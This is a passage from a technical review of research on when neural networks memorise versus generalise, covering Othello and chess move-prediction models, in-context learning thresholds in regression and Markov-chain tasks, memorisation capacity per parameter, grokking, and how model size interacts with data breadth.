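Even with pretraining and further training, the network in Onoda and colleagues' main experiments learned rules that were narrower than the real ones. Its prediction accuracy was 96.2% for a move it had already seen at the same place, 90.4% for the same kind of move from a new position, and 71.4% for a move in a direction it had not yet seen in that game. Clicks were harder to predict, with 72.9% accuracy when a player clicked the same object at the same cell as before and only 34.3% for a new object.

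The network also learned some rules that were too broad. Once it had learned how an object moves, it often predicted that the object would pass through the first wall or other obstacle it met. On these first blocked moves, it correctly predicted no change in only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for a copy not trained on the new game. After seeing five to nineteen blocked moves of the same type, it did at least as well as that copy.

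## How many tasks a model must see before it generalises

Nobody can write down the best way to infer a new game's rules from a recording, so it is hard to tell how far a network trained on 20 puzzle games falls short of it. Researchers have therefore also studied much simpler sequences, where they can write formulas for both the best memorising solution and the best generalising one. They can then check which formula a trained network's predictions match, and how this changes with the number of training tasks.

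Unlike games, these sequences have no board, illegal moves or opponent, and each depends on a single hidden task, such as the slope of a line. The closest equivalent in a game record is something that stays fixed for the whole game, such as the rules or a player's habits. The experiments can show when a transformer learns to recognise familiar tasks and when it learns to work out unfamiliar ones, but not how many positions, players or rule variants a chess or Othello model would need to generalise.

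### Recognising a line or working it out

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023). Each task is a list of eight numbers, *w*. Each example has an input *x*, a list of eight random numbers, and a target *y* = *w*·*x* + noise, where *w*·*x* is the sum of the products of matching entries. The model receives up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each target from the examples before it. It adapts to the task while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

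Before training, the researchers drew *K* tasks at random. Each training sequence used one of these tasks with new inputs and noise, so memorising here means storing the tasks, not the sequences. The main comparison used 128 million sequences for every *K*, so it separates diversity from quantity, unlike the original Othello and Manhattan comparisons.

The memorising solution assumes that the sequence comes from one of the *K* training tasks. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far:

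ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

The weights pᵢ add up to 1, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the main experiments. The generalising solution is ridge regression, which allows for any *w* but treats values near zero as more likely:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, one per row, *y* contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The formula uses no information about which tasks were in the training set.

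As a tiny example, suppose each task is a single slope and the only two training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1. Suppose also that every example has *x* = 1 and happens to contain no noise. The two solutions then estimate the slope as follows:

| True slope | Examples so far | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training task) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (training task) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
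| 0.5 (new task) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new task) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The memorising solution is almost exactly right on the training task after one example, while ridge regression needs more. On the new task, extra examples only bring the memorising solution closer to the wrong answer.

The memorising solution has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, however large *K* is. A transformer that matches ridge regression has therefore not reached the lowest possible training loss.

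### A threshold in the number of tasks

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression, even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising solution was still much worse.

Because this shift was gradual, Raventós and colleagues defined the threshold by the effect of more training. They kept the tasks the same but used two or four times as many sequences. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the model away from ridge regression, as one would expect if seeing each task more often helps it memorise. With 32,768 or more, the extra training moved the model closer to ridge regression. The threshold therefore lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and doubling the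 number of training steps gave the same result. For a smaller transformer it lay between 2,048 and 4,096, so the threshold depends on the network as well as the data.

Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not explain the larger networks' success on new tasks. The researchers blurred each task in the memorising solution by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better.

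The threshold also rose fairly slowly as the tasks became more complex, from roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 values per task to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of values per task, so the transformer did not need to see a fixed share of them. This is encouraging for games, where training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. But the trend is based on only three points, and the researchers also gave the model more examples per sequence when the tasks were longer.

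### Four ways to continue a Markov chain

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses sequences generated by Markov chains. These are slightly closer to game records, because the model predicts the next symbol from a fixed vocabulary. A Markov chain picks each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend only on the symbol before it. With ten symbols, a chain is a 10-by-10 table of probabilities. The researchers drew *K* such tables and trained two-layer transformers on sequences from them.

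They compared the transformers with four predictors:

| Predictor | Evidence it uses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each symbol has appeared | The same frequencies |
| 2-Gen | Which symbols have followed which | Whatever has usually followed the current symbol |
| 1-Mem | How often each symbol has appeared | The table of the training chain that fits best |
| 2-Mem | Which symbols have followed which | The table of the training chain that fits best |

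More exactly, the two memorising predictors average the training tables, weighted by how likely each chain is to have produced the sequence. The generalising predictors just count. If the current symbol is *a* and there are *C* possible symbols, they give the next symbol *b* these probabilities:

- 1-Gen: (times *b* has appeared + 1) / (length of the sequence + *C*)
- 2-Gen: (times *b* has followed *a* + 1) / (times any symbol has followed *a* + *C*)

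For example, suppose there are only two symbols and the sequence so far is ABABABA. The probability of B next is (3 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 44%, under 1-Gen and (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, under 2-Gen.

The network trained on two versions of Othello learned something like the memorising solution, since it estimated which version was being played. No study seems to have tested how many rule variants such a network would have to train on before it inferred unfamiliar rules from the moves.

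The researchers trained networks with *K* between 8 and 1,024 and tracked which predictor each one matched. Soon after training began, nearly all of them matched 1-Gen. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains moved on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, so they never did well on new chains. Networks trained on more than that switched abruptly to 2-Gen, the best possible predictor for new chains. The time this took did not depend on *K*.

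For intermediate values of *K*, the switch to 2-Gen did not last. The training loss kept falling as the network gradually moved towards 2-Mem, while the loss on new chains rose. Researchers call this transient generalisation. An experimenter who tested such a network only at the end of training could wrongly conclude that it had never generalised.

The networks' attention patterns changed at the same points. In the 1-Gen and 1-Mem phases, the first layer spread its attention over the whole sequence. In the other two, it concentrated on the previous symbol, which gave the network information about pairs of adjacent symbols.

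2-Gen and 2-Mem differ in the second layer. In 2-Gen, it attends to symbols that came right after earlier occurrences of the current symbol, a mechanism called an induction head. In 2-Mem, it averages information about pairs from across the sequence into one vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers copied this vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network's predictions followed the table of the chain the vector came from.

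The threshold of 94 seems to depend on which of two mechanisms develops faster. The researchers trained 64 networks, each with different initial weights, on 94 chains. Some switched to 2-Gen early, while others had not switched after 50,000 steps. Slowing the part of the network that learns to attend to the preceding symbol roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network each chain's identity, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. Neither change affected the diversity of the data, so the number of tasks alone cannot predict which solution a network will learn.

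### Does memorising win in the end?

Raventós and colleagues argued that above their threshold, longer training only brings a model closer to the generalising solution. To check this, they trained small transformers for up to 2 million steps. Below the threshold, the distance to ridge regression fell at first and then rose as memorising took over. The step at which it began to rise grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks raised to the power 0.47. By that trend, networks trained on somewhat more than 1,024 tasks should also have reached this turning point within 2 million steps, but their distance to ridge regression fell throughout.

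Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the claim. They measured each network's distance to both solutions and combined the two:

relative distance = ½ × [ 1 + (distance to generalising − distance to memorising) / (distance between the two solutions) ]

The relative distance is 0 for a network that matches the generalising solution and 1 for one that matches the memorising solution. It can rise even while the network gets closer to both. Suppose the solutions are 0.20 apart, and a network's distance to the generalising solution falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance to the memorising solution falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The relative distance then rises from 0.25 to about 0.33.

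After 100,000 steps, networks trained on regression with 256 or 512 tasks still generalised well, but they were approaching the memorising solution faster than the generalising one. Wurgaft and colleagues call this result a refutation, and suspect that memorising would eventually replace generalising at every number of tasks they tested if training lasted long enough.

"Refutation" seems too strong. Both studies found that the distance to ridge regression kept falling, and their conclusions differ mainly on what would happen later. It is also unclear whether 256 or 512 tasks is above the threshold as Raventós and colleagues defined it, since their small transformer needed more than 2,048. The noise variance in the later study was an eighth as large, which makes tasks easier to tell apart and so favours memorising. However, the missing turning points do not prove that memorising would never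 take over, because they would also be missing if the time memorising needs grows very steeply with the number of tasks.

The Markov-chain results suggest that memorising takes longer to appear as the number of training chains, *K*, increases. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports how long networks stayed in the 2-Gen phase before their training loss fell below the lowest that 2-Gen can reach. That time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)². By that formula, memorising would take about four times as long to appear with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000.

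Above 7,000 chains, networks would never switch to memorising, probably because a network of this size cannot store and retrieve that many tables. Wurgaft and colleagues would then be correct below this second threshold, and Raventós and colleagues above it. The figure is an extrapolation, though, and no finite training run can show that a network would never memorise. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, gives about 5,000.

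### A trade between fit and complexity

It is puzzling that networks generalise at all here, since memorising always gives a lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. Their formula gives the log-odds of the memorising solution after *N* training steps:

η = γ N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β)

ΔL is how much a network would reduce its loss on the training tasks by memorising them. C_mem and C_gen are the complexities of the memorising and generalising solutions, each measured as the size in bits of a compressed file containing the program and any data it needs. The memorising solution's file has to include every training task, so it grows with *K*. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. The memorising solution gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) in the predicted output, and the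 generalising solution gets the rest.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The benefit of a better fit accumulates with more training, until memorising takes over when η passes zero. Solving for that moment gives

N* = [ ln 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β) / (γ ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the difference in complexity would quadruple the time to memorising.

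This resembles the earlier compression argument about game records, in which more data eventually favoured the rule over a simpler shortcut. But here the general method is short and the list of tasks is long, so more training eventually favours memorising the tasks. Whether longer training helps a game model generalise may therefore depend on whether its shortcuts are simpler than the rules or are a long list of special cases.

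The formula predicts that a network trained on a given number of tasks will drift towards memorising more slowly as training continues, and that its behaviour will change rapidly near the point where the two solutions are equally likely. It also predicts that the training time before memorising takes over will grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested these predictions on a third kind of sequence, in which the model predicts the colour of the next ball from an urn with an unknown mixture. All three held, though with 256 and 512 urns memorising took over later than predicted. Reaching that point required much longer runs, of up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512.

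The formula fits well overall. The researchers trained networks of several sizes on regression, urn and classification tasks, and fitted the three parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks in each setting. The weight the formula gives to memorising correlated with the networks' relative distance at 0.98 or higher in all three kinds of task.

The measure of complexity is the weakest part of the theory, because the size of a compressed Python program may be a poor guide to what is simple for a transformer. In three of the classification settings, the formula worked well only after the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five. The formula also leaves out effects of the training schedule. At a constant learning rate, networks tended to stop partway to the memorising solution. Lowering the rate over time could take them further, but in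 regression this worked with a warm-up of 500 steps and failed with one of 5,000.

The formula also includes no limit on how much a network can store. It predicts that memorising will eventually replace generalising for any number of tasks, as long as memorising gives a lower loss. If the set of tasks is so large that the two solutions make almost the same predictions, however, ΔL is close to zero and the time to memorising approaches infinity. This would make generalisation permanent for a different reason than the storage limit proposed for Markov chains.

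*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for artificial documents generated from a set of topics. Above a threshold number of topics, the model first learns a general solution and later replaces it with a specialised one. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. The amount of text needed to learn the topics grows in proportion to the number of topics times the vocabulary size. The theory matches the behaviour of trained transformers without any fitted parameters, which is good independent support for the idea that generalisation can be temporary.

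### Many tasks from a small region

The number of tasks doesn't measure how different they are from each other. A model trained on a thousand lines with nearly the same slope may learn little about other slopes. Goddard, Smith and colleagues varied the spread of the tasks separately from their number in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025).

Each regression task was a list of ten numbers, scaled to lie on the surface of a sphere. The training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. A cap extending 90° from the pole covers half the sphere, and one extending 180° covers all of it. In the main experiment, every sequence used a newly drawn task, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited.

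Models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well on new tasks from the same cap but worse on tasks outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including around the opposite pole, where they had no training tasks. Adding noise to the targets raised the threshold to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface. A 105° cap contains about 78%, and even that was not enough for full generalisation, so the training region had to include most of the possible tasks. In three dimensions, the threshold was also about 120°, but a cap of that size covers only three quarters of the sphere. The angle therefore seems to matter more than the share of the surface covered. The threshold did not change with the depth of the network.

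As in the earlier regression study, a model had to depart from the solution with the lowest training loss to generalise. That solution is the best predictor for tasks from the training cap, but on a task outside the cap, it can at best choose the closest task inside. Specialising also helped models when they had only a few examples. On tasks from their own cap, those trained on caps of up to about 90° then beat ordinary least squares, a standard general method.

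The researchers then varied both kinds of diversity at once, training 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of 12 different sizes. There were three outcomes:

- **Too few tasks:** the model fits its training tasks but fails on new ones, even from the same cap.
- **Many tasks from a small cap:** the model also handles new tasks from that cap, but not from elsewhere.
- **Many tasks from a large cap:** the model handles tasks from the whole sphere.

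A large collection of expert games may resemble many regression tasks drawn from a small cap. That would fit the failures after random openings, and it would mean that adding more expert games would not move a model into the third group. The comparison is loose because chess positions and rule sets have no natural measure of difference like the angle between two regression tasks.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity in terms of the low-dimensional subspaces that tasks come from, and finds that diverse tasks can let a model generalise to regions with zero probability in training. Diversity also sped up training, because the model first learned what the tasks had in common and then learned their differences much faster.

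### Calculating the error

For a simple enough network, researchers can derive the errors on paper. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, studied regression with a single attention layer from which they had removed the nonlinear step. The prediction is then linear in the network's weights θ, and gradient descent in very small steps has an exact solution:

θ(t) = θ* + e^(−At) × (θ(0) − θ*)

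Here *t* is the training time, A is a matrix computed from the training data, and θ* is the set of weights that training eventually reaches.

With tasks of ten numbers, the network has 110 weights that affect its predictions. When Bai and Huang trained it on 10 sequences, the training error fell almost to zero while the test error rose. With 100 sequences, the test error fell steadily. Ten sequences can determine at most ten combinations of the 110 weights, so the network can fit those sequences without getting close to weights that work for other tasks. This is a mathematically precise case of the problem with narrow game records, which don't contain enough information to determine the rules.

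Every sequence in this model has its own task, so the number of tasks and the amount of data increase together, and the result cannot show which of them matters. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) separates them by keeping the total at 1.2 million sequences while increasing the number of tasks from 24 to 192. The gap between performance on training tasks and on new tasks narrowed. In a learner with fixed features, some of this came from worse performance on the training tasks, whereas in one that learned its own features, it came mainly from better performance on new tasks.

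Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, used a similar simplified network to calculate the error when the training and test tasks come from different distributions. Part of the error measures how badly the two match. It is proportional to

Σ over directions of (variation of the test tasks) × (penalty from training)

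when the two sets of tasks vary along the same directions. The penalty is larger for directions in which the training tasks varied less. Suppose there are two directions with penalties of 0.1 and 0.9. If 90% of the variation in the test tasks is in the first direction, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If 90% is in the second, it is 0.82.

This measure also predicted how the error of an ordinary two-layer transformer would change with the test tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A much simpler comparison of the variation in each direction reached 0.96, so the details of the theory add little predictive power to the basic idea of matching.

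In the simplified network, adding training tasks could increase the error when the test tasks varied mainly in directions that were weak in training, because the extra tasks helped the network specialise in the stronger directions. Training on the same distribution as the test was also not always best. With few training tasks, concentrating them in the most important directions could work better, because the network learned those directions well instead of learning every direction poorly. This advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew.

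The robotics study of demonstrated movements found the opposite, that less variety worked better in larger collections. The two results may be compatible, because that study varied how a task was carried out, while Letey and colleagues varied the tasks themselves.

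## How model size interacts with the breadth of data

The number of training tasks a network needs before it generalises depends partly on its size. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, a larger transformer needed several times as many tasks as a smaller one. A larger network can store more training tasks, so it can fit more of them without learning a general method. If the same is true of games, a larger model trained on a narrow collection should rely more on memorised games than a smaller one and do worse in unfamiliar positions.

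However, there is also good reason to expect a larger network to learn more of the rules than a smaller one from the same games. Huang and colleagues worked out which features a network with limited capacity should keep, and found that it should drop the ones that rarely matter first. In expert games, these probably include many of the conditions that decide whether an unusual move is legal. A larger network has room for more of them.

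### How many games fit in Othello-GPT

A network can memorise its training games only if it has enough capacity to store them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much transformers can store by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so recording it takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a model's predictions let a string be recorded in 300 bits, the model has stored the other 404.

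The total amount stored rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter across networks of different sizes. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Othello-GPT has 25.3 million parameters, according to Cao and colleagues. A typical turn in a random game offers roughly eight legal moves, so each move carries about 3 bits. This gives a rough estimate:

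- storage in the network: 25.3 million × 3.6 ≈ 91 million bits
- one random game: 60 × 3 = 180 bits
- random games that fit: 91 million / 180 ≈ 500,000

Storing the 112,000 championship games in the training set would take at most about 20 million bits, less than a quarter of what the network can hold. Storing the 20 million random games would take 3.6 billion bits, about 40 times the network's capacity.

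The 180 bits cover only the choice among legal moves, so the estimate assumes the network has already learned the rules. A network that had learned only that nobody plays on an occupied square would need about 270 bits per game, so about 335,000 games would fit. The storage figure is also uncertain, with published estimates ranging from 2 to 4 bits per parameter according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). At 180 bits per game, that range gives 280,000 to 560,000 games.

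Even if every parameter were a 32-bit number and every bit stored information about a game, only about 4.5 million of the 20 million random training games would fit. Othello-GPT therefore still cannot have memorised most of them.

But the estimate doesn't rule out a large collection of local heuristics, which would take up far less space than 20 million games. Li and colleagues' test with a quarter of the game tree removed doesn't rule this out either.

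The estimate also does not show that the championship model memorised its games, only that it had room to. The model chose legal moves about 95% of the time in games it had not seen, so it must have learned something that applies beyond its training games.

### When the data outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues also trained models on short pieces of web text, which contain general patterns to learn. They counted information about a text as memorised only if the model predicted that text better than a reference model trained on much more data.

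Morris and colleagues found that models memorised small datasets. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its predictions of new text got worse, but they improved quickly once the text exceeded that capacity. This pattern is called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts, which leads it to learn general patterns.

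Further support comes from a test that gave models the first half of a training text and checked whether they could complete it. Models trained on very large datasets could still complete some of these texts, but they completed unseen texts about as often, so their successes came from generalising.

This fits the Othello results well. The random collection, unlike the championship collection, far exceeds the network's capacity, and the model trained on it handled detours much better. It also suggests that a larger network needs more games before it has to generalise.

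However, a network can generalise long before it reaches the limit of what it can memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime *p* like the hours on a clock. They trained each network on half of the possible problems and tested it on the other half. Some networks had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers but generalised straight away. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking.

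Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. To time memorising on its own, they gave networks the same amount of data with random answers. If *f* is the share of a network's capacity that the answers take up, the time to memorise them was about

12 × e^(11.1 × f) passes through the data

A network needs about 3,100 passes to memorise answers that take up half of its capacity. A network five times as large needs only about 37 to memorise the same answers, which take up a tenth of its capacity. By the researchers' fit, the same increase in size makes generalising only about six times as fast, so memorising tends to finish first in larger networks.

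Across ten primes, the network size at which memorising became faster predicted the size at which networks consistently memorised first, with a rank correlation of 0.99, although the change usually came in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The pattern also depended on the amount of data. For the three largest primes, 193, 197 and 199, no network size consistently memorised first.

In this experiment, even the networks that memorised first went on to learn division. Their training data covered half of all possible problems, chosen at random, so it contained plenty of evidence for the rule. Expert games may do much less to push a network beyond what it has memorised.

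The study's storage estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, is also far below the estimate for random strings. At that rate, Othello-GPT could hold only about 110,000 random games, and the championship collection might barely fit. The two studies used different networks, data and training methods, so a storage figure from one is only a rough guide to the other.

### Larger chess models trained on the same games

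Walker and Lyons (2026) give the clearest evidence that larger models can generalise better in games, in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*. They trained networks to read a list of chess moves and output the exact position after each move. A position has 75 labels: 64 for the squares and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, possible en passant captures (a special pawn move) and two move counters. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right.

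Training a network to output the correct board position is more direct than training it to predict moves and then using a probe to look for a representation of the board. The network's accuracy then measures how well it has learned to update the board.

Every network trained on the same set of about 10 million human games from Lichess. The four designs were a transformer and three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), which update a memory after each move instead of looking back over the whole game. Each design came in four sizes, from about 3 million to 43 million parameters, with width and depth increasing together.

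They tested the networks on 10,000 human games and 10,000 random ones. The human games averaged 69 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and the random games averaged 328. To separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of length, the researchers also cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones. The table shows the share of exact positions for two of the designs:

| Network | Parameters | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
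|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.1 million | 26.69% | 12.38% | 2.63% |
| Transformer | 7.8 million | 74.44% | 39.10% | 8.58% |
| Transformer | 18.1 million | 99.86% | 92.51% | 59.45% |
| Transformer | 36.7 million | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| Mamba-3 | 3.3 million | 51.97% | 26.47% | 5.66% |
| Mamba-3 | 8.7 million | 98.13% | 81.62% | 33.31% |
| Mamba-3 | 21.0 million | 99.94% | 97.52% | 68.78% |
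| Mamba-3 | 43.3 million | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |

At around 18 million parameters, all four designs got between 99.85% and 99.94% of the human positions exactly right, so it was hard to tell them apart on human games. On random games of the same lengths, they ranged from 92.5% to 98.1%. At the largest size, the range on random games was 96.6% to 99.0%.

Larger networks did better out of distribution without any new data. For the transformer, the gap in accuracy between human and random games first widened, from 14 percentage points at 3 million parameters to 35 at 8 million, because accuracy on human games improved sooner. It then fell to 7.4 points at 18 million parameters and 2.6 at 37 million. Someone who tested only the two smallest transformers could have concluded that increasing model size widens the gap.

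The 18-million-parameter transformer made about 50 times as many errors on random games as on human ones, and the 37-million-parameter one made about 65 times as many. These ratios are imprecise because errors on human games were so rare. The larger network made fewer errors on both kinds of game, but the ratios are not evidence that it was more evenly reliable across the two.

The improvement can't come from storing more training games. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest transformer could store about 13 bits per game, far too few to record even one midgame position. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test also appeared in training, but the largest networks were at least 99.93% accurate on the rest. Every individual move in the random games appeared somewhere in the training data, so unfamiliar moves don't explain the errors on those games.

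### Long games and network design

Full-length random games were much harder, even for the largest networks. The largest transformer got nearly every position right in the first 20 moves, 73% around move 250, 38% around move 330 and almost none after move 400, a point very few human games reach.

Part of the problem was that the networks had to output the move number, and training contained few examples of very high ones. The largest Gated DeltaNet got 61.2% of positions exactly right in full-length games, the lowest score of the four designs. Without the two move counters, its score was 87.4%, above the transformer's 81.1%. Some of these failures are therefore weak evidence of whether a network can track the pieces, as are the failures of other chess models after move 150.

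Larger models helped less consistently with long games. Doubling the transformer from 18 million to 37 million parameters raised its full-length score by 13 points, but a similar increase in SLiCE's size raised its score by less than 3.

The network's design mattered as well as its size. At around 8 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet got 88.4% of positions right in the shortened random games, compared with 39.1% for the transformer. The transformer needed more than twice as many parameters to beat Gated DeltaNet's score.

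Walker and Lyons also limited how each move could change a recurrent network's memory. A limited version of SLiCE with 27 million parameters scored 91.3% on the shortened random games, while the ordinary version scored 94.4% with only 19 million. The limit did not change the number of parameters in Gated DeltaNet. It lowered that model's score by 8 points at 8 million parameters but did not lower it at the largest size, so greater size can apparently make up for some design weaknesses.

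The study reports one final network for each size and design, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Because it used only one training dataset, its results show how size affects networks trained on human games, but not whether larger networks benefit more from broader data.

Larger networks can also play better chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves. Networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters reached tournament ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299, and solved 88.9%, 94.5% and 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in training. The program offered the networks only legal moves, so these results measure how well they played, not whether they knew the rules. The improvement slowed with size,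 as a 15-fold increase added 234 rating points and another doubling added 40.

### Varying size and diversity together

Among Othello studies, Yuan and Søgaard come closest to varying both model size and data breadth. They trained small, medium and large versions of their models on either 20,000 championship games or 20,000 random games, then measured how often the models chose illegal moves in held-out games of the same kind. Larger models made fewer errors with both collections, and the improvement was greater with random games.

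The researchers suggest that larger models are better at learning structured patterns across varied situations. A simpler explanation is that the models trained on random games made more errors, so they had more room to improve. GPT-2 trained on 20,000 random games had about 1.5 times the error rate of GPT-2 trained on 20,000 championship games. If increasing model size removed the same fraction of errors in both cases, the error rate would fall by more for random games.

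These results are hard to explain by storage alone. A collection of 20,000 random games contains about 3.6 million bits, so even a network the size of Othello-GPT could store it 25 times over. Larger models had more spare capacity, but they did better on games they had not seen.

The sharp drop in errors between 2 million and 20 million random games raises a similar problem. It occurred in all seven designs, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, whose standard versions have at least 7 billion parameters. At the estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store about 140 million random games. If the study used models of that size, a lack of storage capacity cannot explain why they started to generalise.

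The experiment tested each model on games from the same source as its training games, so it doesn't show whether a larger model trained on championship games would handle a detour better. No published study seems to have trained small and large models on both narrow and broad collections with the same number of games, then tested every model on both kinds.

Marosi and Antal trained chess models of several sizes on games without checks. At every size they tried, these models were much worse than normally trained models at telling legal replies to check from illegal ones, so greater size did not make up for the missing examples.

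A full comparison would need to measure legal moves directly, because a larger model can have a lower loss and still track the situation less well. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) reports such a case in models that generate videos of action sequences. After training on 1.5 million videos, a billion-parameter model had a lower prediction error than a 70-million-parameter model but did worse on all three measures of whether the videos showed the correct results.

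### Width, depth and the thresholds

In the simpler experiments on task diversity, a larger network can make generalising less likely. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the sequence separately. Wider networks were more prone to memorising, so they needed more training tasks to keep generalising for the same length of training.

Their formula accounts for this through β, which sets how strongly a network favours simpler solutions. The fitted β fell exponentially as the networks got wider. For example, if the memorising solution takes 100,000 bits to describe and the generalising one takes 5,000, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the penalty for complexity from about 170 to 48. With α at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, memorising then takes over about 12 times sooner.

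These numbers are invented, but their direction agrees with the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for their larger transformer and with the faster memorising in Song and Ye's larger networks.

Goddard and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers on tasks from a cap on a sphere, then tested them on tasks from the opposite side. All three models needed a cap of about 120° to generalise. The caps increased in steps of 15°, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of depth, but extra layers clearly did not make up for a narrow range of tasks.

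This is compatible with the results on width, because Goddard and colleagues varied depth and measured how widely the tasks had to spread, while Wurgaft and colleagues varied width and measured how many tasks were needed. Nobody seems to have tested whether a wider network would need a larger cap. Song and Ye varied depth in their arithmetic experiments, but could compare predicted and observed sizes in only two cases, too few to draw a conclusion.

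Greater size helped in chess but encouraged memorising in regression. A likely reason is that different kinds of solution have the lowest training loss in the two settings. In the regression experiments, the memorising solution has the lowest loss, so a network that can fit the training data more closely moves away from the general method. In Walker and Lyons' experiment, the rules of chess give the right answer for every training position, so a network that fits those positions more closely has a good chance of getting closer to the rules, especially when it is too small to store the games.

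Models that predict the next move of human games fall in between. The rules help them predict, but so do popular openings and the habits of players at different levels. A larger model could learn more about both the rules and these patterns, so it might predict human games more accurately without improving as much in unfamiliar positions. The large improvement in tracking the board may not carry over fully to these models.
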